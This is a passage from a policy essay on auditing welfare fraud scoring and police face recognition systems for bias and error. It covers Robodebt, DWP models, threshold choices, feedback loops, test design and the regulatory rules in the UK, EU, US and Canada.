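These audits all assume that a correct decision exists and that the agency is trying to reach it. Australia's Robodebt scheme did not meet that assumption. From 2015, the government compared benefit records with annual income data from the tax office. It spread each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment if the average was higher than the income they had reported.

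A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half of the year, then lose their job, claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, averaging would produce a false overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a total debt of A$5,850.

Suppose Australia's Robodebt scheme had raised false debts against 30 per cent of honest claimants in every ethnic group. The ratio of error rates between groups would be 1, the Gini coefficient would be 0, and the scheme would pass every test of equal error rates. An auditor who accepted the agency's own calculations as ground truth would also find an overall error rate of zero. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, and a royal commission later condemned the scheme as neither fair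 nor legal.

An auditor can catch this kind of failure by recalculating a small random sample of debts by hand from the law and the original payslips. If 30 per cent of debts are false, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one. The auditor also needs a lawyer to confirm that the agency may legally use the rule. Both checks should come before any comparison between groups, because there is no point in equalising error rates if the calculation itself is unlawful.

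Comparisons between groups also leave out mistakes that the agency isn't looking for. A fraud model can treat every group equally and still do nothing for people who are paid too little. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP estimates that it overpaid £6.8 billion through fraud in 2025–26, and that claimants missed out on £3.7 billion because of their own mistakes, such as failing to report a change that would have raised their benefit.

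### Cut-offs set by the number of investigators

Agencies normally keep a face recognition threshold fixed once they set it. Fraud offices often use a cut-off that varies, because they have a set number of investigators. If staff can review 1,000 claims a month, they review the 1,000 with the highest scores, so the cut-off rises or falls with the number of claims.

This changes the gap between groups even if the software stays the same. In the next table, scores in two groups of equal size follow bell curves with the same spread, but group B's average is half a standard deviation higher.

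| Claims in the month | Share reviewed | Reviews in group A | Reviews in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 329 | 671 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 259 | 741 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 203 | 797 | 3.9 |

The ratio almost doubles as the caseload grows, because a higher cut-off is further out in the tails of the two curves, while the difference shrinks from about 14 percentage points to about 1. An auditor would therefore conclude that the system had become less fair if they measured only the ratio, and fairer if they measured only the difference.

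When a welfare office reviews only as many of the highest-scoring claims as its investigators can handle, a claimant's chance of review depends on who else claims that month. If a factory closure brought in thousands of claims with high scores, they would push other people's claims out of the review queue. If the office hired more investigators, it would also review claims with lower scores. The office should record the cut-off score each week and calculate error rates at several fixed shares of claims, such as the top 1, 5 and 20 per cent. It can then tell whether a change in error rates came from the software or the workload.

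### Models that learn from their own checks

Agencies often train fraud models on the results of their own earlier investigations. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a model trained on the outcomes of past advances. Police forces, by contrast, usually buy face matching software that its developer trained on pictures of other people, so a false alert in the street does not become training data.

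Suppose two groups each file 100,000 claims, and 4 per cent of the claims in each group are fraudulent. An office checks 2,000 claims from group A and 3,000 from group B, chosen at random within each group, and finds 80 and 120 frauds. If the developer treats every unchecked claim as honest, the recorded fraud rates are 0.08 and 0.12 per cent, and group B looks 1.5 times as risky as group A.

If the office then divides its next 5,000 checks in proportion to these rates, it will again check 2,000 and 3,000 claims and find 80 and 120 frauds. The gap will continue forever, even though there is no real difference between the groups. The result is worse if the office checks only group B because its recorded rate is higher. It will then find no fraud in group A and take this as proof that it chose the right group to check.

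Dividing the number of frauds by the number of checks corrects the problem in this example, since 80 out of 2,000 and 120 out of 3,000 are both 4 per cent. Real models choose people by many details at once, so the correction requires some random checks of every kind of claim. DWP does such checks, but it withholds the description of its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses the results for training.

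Retraining can also make a model treat the agency's mistakes as claimants' errors. The National Audit Office disputes how DWP classifies some overpayments. If claimants misreport income from another benefit, DWP may record the error as theirs, even though it already has the correct figure. Failing to take such income into account cost DWP an estimated £62 million in 2025–26. A model trained on these labels could learn to associate receiving several benefits with claimant error.

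Britain's visa system had a similar feedback loop. From 2015 the Home Office used a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Applications rated red received more scrutiny, and campaigners argued that the resulting refusals then helped to justify treating the applicants' nationalities as risky. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged the tool in court.

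Refusal rates alone couldn't have settled whether the ratings were biased, because a refusal is an officer's decision, not proof that the applicant had bad intentions. The Home Office could have measured the rating's influence by giving the same files to two groups of officers and showing the rating to only one group. If officers refused 30 per cent of red-rated files when they saw the rating and 20 per cent when they did not, the rating would account for a third of the refusals in the first group. DWP's practice of hiding the source of a referral would prevent this effect.

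### Planted cases and repeated tests

A benefits office can test its scoring system with altered claims, much as testers send known volunteers past a camera. It can copy a real claim, change only the claimant's nationality or age, and check whether the score changes. This detects direct use of that detail but not the effect of related ones, such as how far a student lives from their parents. DUO's rules would therefore have passed a test that changed only ethnicity.

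Planted claims are more useful for testing staff. The office can add complete, honest files to the review queue and count how often staff reject them in each group. It can't measure the share of fraud caught as reliably, because its testers have to invent the fraud, and what they invent will resemble schemes they already know. A model that finds 90 per cent of planted frauds might find far fewer real ones.

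When a new version of the model arrives, the office should run last year's claims through both versions, with the same number of referrals from each. The two versions will usually agree on most claims, so staff need to check only the claims on which they differ. Staff investigated the referrals that the new version drops last year, so they now need to check only a random sample of the claims that it adds.

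A test set of old claims, like one of old camera footage, gradually becomes less representative of current cases, so the office should replace part of it each year with newly checked claims.

### A monitoring plan for a benefit fraud model

Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims a year from each of two groups and has enough staff to check 10,000 of them. It checks the 8,000 highest-scoring claims and a random sample of 2,000 others. Before launch, it decides that honest people in one group may be at most 1.25 times as likely to be referred as those in the other, which is the upper limit DWP uses for disparities.

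| When | What the office does | What leads to action |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Recalculates a sample of decisions by hand and tests the model on randomly checked past claims | An unlawful rule, or a ratio above 1.25 |
| Every week | Records the cut-off, the number of claims and the referrals in each group | A change in the referral ratio at a fixed share of claims |
| Every quarter | Plants 100 honest files from each group in the review queue | Staff rejecting one group's files clearly more often |
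| With each new version | Compares old and new referrals and checks a sample of those added | A ratio above 1.25, or a large loss of detected fraud |
| Every year | Publishes the counts for each group, including delays and successful appeals | A ratio above 1.25 for the year |

The next table shows possible results after one year.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Referred by the model | 3,000 | 5,000 |
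| Referrals confirmed as fraud | 900 (30%) | 1,250 (25%) |
| Frauds found in 1,000 random checks | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds missed | 1,940 | 1,900 |
| Share of fraud caught, with 95% interval | 32% (23 to 42%) | 40% (30 to 50%) |
| Share of honest people referred | 2.2% | 3.9% |

Honest people in group B are 1.8 times as likely to be referred as those in group A, so the model fails. This result is reliable because the number of missed frauds hardly affects it. The difference in the share of fraud caught is much less certain because it depends on only 20 frauds in each random sample. The office would need several years of random checks, or many more checks each year, to establish whether the model misses more fraud in group A.

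If the office had used the 2,000 random checks on more high-scoring claims instead, it might have found up to about 500 more frauds. But without the random checks, it could not have estimated how much fraud it missed, and the next version of the model would have been trained only on claims that the current version selected.

The office now tests a retrained version on the year's claims. The new version drops 1,500 of the 8,000 referrals, including 330 confirmed frauds, and adds 1,500 others. Staff check 300 of the added claims and find 36 frauds, which suggests about 180 among all 1,500, give or take 55. The new version would therefore catch about 150 fewer frauds a year.

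This version would also refer about 2,700 honest people in group A and 3,300 in group B for review, compared with 2,100 and 3,750 before. The ratio between the groups would fall from 1.8 to about 1.2, which is within the limit, but 150 more honest people would face a review in total. The office could look for a better version or accept this one, and it should publish these figures with its decision.

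DWP withholds many details of its model because fraudsters could use them. This is a good reason to hide the scoring formula, but a weaker reason to hide counts by group. A fraudster who knew that the model rarely refers people with a reported illness might pretend to be ill, but DWP has already published the referral ratio for that group. Random checks also make this trick less useful, because nobody can avoid them by changing the details of a claim.

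## Who should audit, and with what powers

An office that monitors its own fraud model, or a police force that tests its own cameras, also decides whether anyone else hears about a bad result. In biometrics, outside public laboratories do much of the testing, and NIST names the developers when it publishes its results. Britain also has such a laboratory, but its findings did not stop the police from using biased software.

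### The argument for copying biometrics

The case for extending this model to welfare, tax and visa systems has five premises:

1. Suppliers and agencies both gain from a favourable result, so a public laboratory with nothing to sell should run the tests.
2. Developers can tune software to data they have seen, so the laboratory should keep its test data hidden.
3. Software, settings and people change, so the laboratory should repeat its tests.
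4. Buyers can't avoid a poor product unless they know which one it is, so the laboratory should name the developers when it publishes results.
5. Results are comparable only if testers measure the same thing in the same way, so they need a shared standard.

NIST's tests support all five for face recognition. They showed differences between search algorithms that a buyer could hardly have learned about from advertising. One algorithm had an 81-fold gap in error rates between groups, while another kept every group within three times the rate of East European women.

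### A test with only one entrant

The comparison with biometrics is weakest on the need for a shared standard. NIST could run 189 algorithms on the same photographs because they all did the same task. Only DWP scores requests for Universal Credit advances, so a ranking would not help anyone choose between systems. Fraud also differs from one benefit to the next, so a common set of test claims would fit none of them well.

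An auditor can standardise the procedure instead of the data. Every agency would check random cases, count errors in the same way and hand over some of the checked cases for a hidden test. The auditor would score those cases with the agency's model and with simple alternatives, such as last year's version or a short list of rules.

Giving some of the random checks to the auditor would leave the agency with less training data. If an office makes 4,000 random checks a year and finds fraud in 4 per cent of them, it has 160 frauds to learn from, and giving half to the auditor leaves 80. If a model catches 40 per cent of the auditor's 80 frauds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate is about 29 to 51 per cent. That is precise enough to show whether the model beats random selection, but the auditor would have to pool several years of data to compare groups.

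### What publication gives away

DWP's concern that publishing results would help fraudsters is most justified for the share of fraud caught in each group. If an agency announced that it caught 40 per cent of fraud by single people and 5 per cent of fraud by couples, a fraudster would know to apply as half of a couple. The rate at which an agency wrongly refers honest people is less useful to a fraudster, because a low rate can mean either accurate targeting or little scrutiny.

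The agency could publish wrong referrals by group and give the auditor the rest in confidence. The authority that monitors EU citizens' rights has already inspected secret details of DWP's model to check whether nationality was a risk factor, but readers had to take its answer on trust. An auditor who keeps some results secret should at least publish the method, the number of cases and the limits the system had to meet.

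### Scores that developers can game

A developer who submits many versions of a program can get a misleadingly low error rate by luck, even when the test data are hidden. Suppose ten versions each have a true false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 per cent, and the laboratory runs each on 1,000 new non-mated searches. The versions will average about ten false positives, but the best will typically produce five or six, and the developer can advertise that result. The laboratory can correct for this luck by retesting the best version on new data before publishing its score.

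Agencies can also meet a fairness target without helping anyone. If an office wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest people in one group and 2 per cent in another, it can cut the ratio from 2 to 1.25 by raising the second rate to 3.2 per cent. Limiting each group's error rate as well as the ratio makes this much harder.

### When a pass makes a system look legitimate

Some campaigners object to the whole approach. Privacy International (2026) says the starting point should be "whether these technologies should be deployed at all" or whether less intrusive means would do. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls face recognition in itself a disproportionate interference with people's rights and asks for broad bans on live use. StopWatch, which campaigns on police stops, complains in *Turning a spotlight on stop and search* that the British government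 "is asking how to legalise what it is already scaling".

These groups are right that an audit of error rates can't settle whether the state should scan a crowd, and that passing one can make people think the question is settled. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm for searching custody photographs as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". But when the National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm, the planned replacement, whether error rates differed between demographic groups depended on the threshold used.

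But refusing to test a system would not make it go away. Police searched with Cognitec's software for years before the public saw a test of it. Tests can also end a project, as Amsterdam's pilot did. The better answer to the campaigners is to decide first, and separately from testing, whether to permit a use. *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), from the academic project PROBabLE Futures, proposes making specified uses an offence unless the police meet the legal requirements. Under that rule, a good test result would be one condition of use and could not replace the others.

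### How the biometric model failed in Britain

The laboratory tested the police database's software and found the gap, and the Home Office had the draft findings in March 2024. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the findings only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told", since the ICO was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

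The laboratory was independent of the supplier, but that did not get its findings to the public. The elected police commissioners complained that neither the affected communities nor the sector's leading bodies had heard of the failures, and concluded that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework" (APCC). There had also been no biometrics commissioner, one of the specialist watchdogs, for almost a year before William Webster took up the post in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

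Essex Police asked its supplier for evidence of independent bias testing before it bought live face recognition. According to Jennings, it received 2022 results from NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security. The NIST results were false match rates (FMRs) for Corsight's algorithm at a threshold that gave an FMR of 1 in 1,000 for white men.

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| White men | 0.0010 |
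| Black men | 0.0007 |
| White women | 0.0005 |
| Black women | 0.0011 |

Jennings subtracts the lowest rate from the highest and presents the result, 0.0006, as the smallest gap of any algorithm submitted. The test was genuine and independent, but its threshold was far too lenient to represent a police deployment. With a watchlist of 2,000 people, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about two false matches for every passer-by. To keep the false positive identification rate below 1 in 1,000, in line with police guidance, the force would need a false match rate of about 1 in 2 million. The figures also leave out Asian people.

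The force's own test in July 2024 had a similar weakness. Officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities took part, and the force judged the software safe at a threshold of 45 because the test produced no false positives. At the rate the National Physical Laboratory later measured, scaled to a watchlist of 2,000, one false positive would be expected in about 7,500 walks past the camera. In the laboratory's test at that threshold, Black women set off false alerts about 40 times as often as white people. The force chose a stricter threshold, 55, for its deployments.

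Jennings explains that there was "no nationally agreed standard" for live face recognition, so each force had to make reasonable efforts to get test results from its supplier. According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, algorithms funded by the Home Office must undergo independent bias tests. A force that buys software with its own money can fall outside that rule.

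### What other duties and powers would have changed

If the Home Office had been required to report the laboratory's findings within 30 days, the ICO would have known about them by April 2024, about 19 months earlier than it did and before police chiefs raised the threshold in September and lowered it again in October.

The ICO already had strong powers at that point. According to its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), it can demand information, carry out compulsory audits, impose fines and order an organisation to stop processing personal data. But a regulator has to know there is something to ask about. Organisations must consult the ICO about high risks they can't reduce, but only before they start processing. The police had been using the software for years when the laboratory found the bias.

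Disclosure might not have changed the threshold. When the findings became public in December 2025, the ICO demanded answers and the government sent in inspectors, yet the Home Office said in November 2026 that forces could roll out the new algorithm only from the following year. A power to impose a minimum threshold in the meantime would have had a more direct effect. At about 25,000 searches a month, forces ran some 350,000 searches between the reversal of October 2024 and the publication of the findings. Suspending the searches would have deprived the police of every correct identification, so a better order would have kept the higher threshold while forces measured how many useful leads they were losing.

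In Essex, a duty to disclose test results would have done little before the launch, because the force had none from conditions like its own. A duty to test on the street first would have brought the Cambridge test forward by at least six months. A power to suspend deployments would have added little in August 2025, when the force stopped them itself, but at the restart a regulator could have used it to insist on an independent test of the changed algorithm. A publication deadline would also have helped, because the Cambridge and laboratory reports came out only on 13 March 2026, more than a year after the actors walked past the cameras.

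### The law in December 2026

In the leading British case, Cardiff resident Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition to scan crowds that included him. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had broken the law in several ways, including by breaching the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex, though the court did not find that it was biased. The judges held that the force could not delegate this duty and was not excused from it because the supplier kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. They also rejected the argument that human review of alerts was enough.

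The equality duty binds every public authority, so the court's reasoning also matters for welfare models. The duty requires reasonable enquiries, but the court set no error rates, sample sizes or thresholds. Computer Weekly reported that the government later told a parliamentary committee that police forces were now satisfying the duty because of independent testing. The supplier's figures in Essex show that such testing may reveal little about a particular deployment.

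In November 2026 the government announced a legal framework that would require police technology to undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. It would also create a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction against a force. The Home Office says the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the framework would cover police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometrics for law enforcement or some safeguarding work, and would keep their systems under review. It would not cover benefit fraud scores like DWP's. The government plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, which Webster was still waiting to see on 17 November.

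The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties. Its high-risk category includes many systems used for remote biometric identification, to decide on public benefits, or to assess visa applicants. Software that only verifies a claimed identity is not on the biometric list, and according to the Act's preamble, systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and record the system's accuracy for specific groups in a technical file. They must also monitor the system after sale, and agencies must monitor it in use. Regulators can see the technical file, but the public has no general right to it.

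An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The law will let many suppliers assess their own systems, so it does not create a European equivalent of NIST.

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and stop using it if it doesn't comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The 2024 memorandum it replaced included an instruction to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. The current instruction, to document possible effects on civil rights, is less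 specific. M-25-21 does not bind state and city police forces.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as those on benefits and visas. Departments must publish an impact assessment, test the data and model for unintended bias before launch, and monitor outcomes on a schedule. Higher-impact systems also need peer review. A police search for a suspect is not normally an administrative decision, so the directive offers little protection there.

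| Rule | Error rates by group | Record of the threshold in use | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK equality duty after *Bridges* | Reasonable checks for bias, no set measure | Not specified | Implied, because the duty continues |
| UK plan of November 2026 | Independent bias tests, measure undecided | Undecided | Promised |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, accuracy for specific groups | Not specified | Yes |
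| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Canadian directive | Bias tests, no set measure | Not specified | Yes |

None of the rules in force explicitly requires an agency to log each threshold it uses, with the date and reason for every change. Such a log would take almost no effort to keep, and it would have shown the British public what police chiefs did in 2024. Departments can write more precise rules. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the Home Office's immigration enforcement arm adopted rules for live face recognition in October 2026 that include accuracy thresholds.

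### What agencies, police, regulators and campaigners want

The British government wants to expand face recognition under clearer rules and is paying to triple the number of camera vans. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls the technology "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". The policing minister, Sarah Jones, accepts that it needs limits and told the BBC she would not expect police to use it over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

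Police leaders mostly welcome national rules. Al Murray, director of PoliceAI, says the benefits are greatest when "innovation is matched by strong safeguards, transparency and public accountability". Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, puts more weight on the officer who makes the final decision. The public also seems to want consistent rules. In research for the ICO, 91 per cent of respondents thought all British forces should follow the same rules on face recognition, but only 42 per cent thought they did.

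Regulators disagree about whether a single body should handle all oversight. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes a single body as a way to simplify a "cluttered regulatory landscape", but asks whether it will have enough money and who will judge each technology. The ICO opposes giving one body all the oversight functions. It fears contradictory decisions and warns that reducing its own role could endanger data sharing with the EU. But it concedes that data protection law is "not well placed to address technical standards in isolation", which is a good argument for a specialist body alongside the ICO.

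Civil liberties groups want stronger limits and more openness. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that facial recognition spread without specific legislation, and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, said the government should have halted police use until the consultation ended. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) addresses who should decide when police can use biometric technologies and how the law should guard against bias and discrimination. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wants a legal duty to publish evaluations and performance by demographic group, access for researchers, and independent approval before the riskiest deployments. Digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint list of "minimum, necessary" protections in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

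### Powers that fit the failures

The Home Office consulted on powers for a regulator, including requesting information, investigating misuse, issuing compliance notices and seeking injunctions. These all work best when the regulator already suspects a problem. Parliament should also require agencies and suppliers to report any credible finding of unequal error rates within a fixed time, even if the finding is still in draft. Drafts can be wrong, so the regulator could keep them confidential for a few months while the laboratory checked them.

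That duty belongs in the statute. The government intends to put detailed standards in a code of practice, but the ICO warns that regulators usually can't enforce such codes directly. Technical details that will change, such as sample sizes and the format of results, still belong in the code.

For biometrics, the National Physical Laboratory or a similar body should do the testing, with a right to publish after a set delay even if its customer objects. The regulator should be able to order a stricter threshold at once and a full suspension for up to, say, 28 days. Any extension would need a court's approval. The police would object that an unelected official could interrupt the search for a murderer. An exception for immediate threats to life, with each use recorded, would meet most of that objection.

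For benefit and tax models, a national audit office or inspector general would be a better auditor than a biometric laboratory. These bodies already examine the agencies' confidential records and know how the programmes work. They should be able to choose the random checks themselves, run the agency's model on hidden cases and plant files in its review queues. At present they can usually only recommend changes. In 2025 the US tax inspectorate found that the tax agency had set no measurable goals for reducing its racial disparity in audits, but the inspectorate could not impose any. A welfare or tax agency that misses a published limit should therefore have to fix the model by a set date or switch to random selection.
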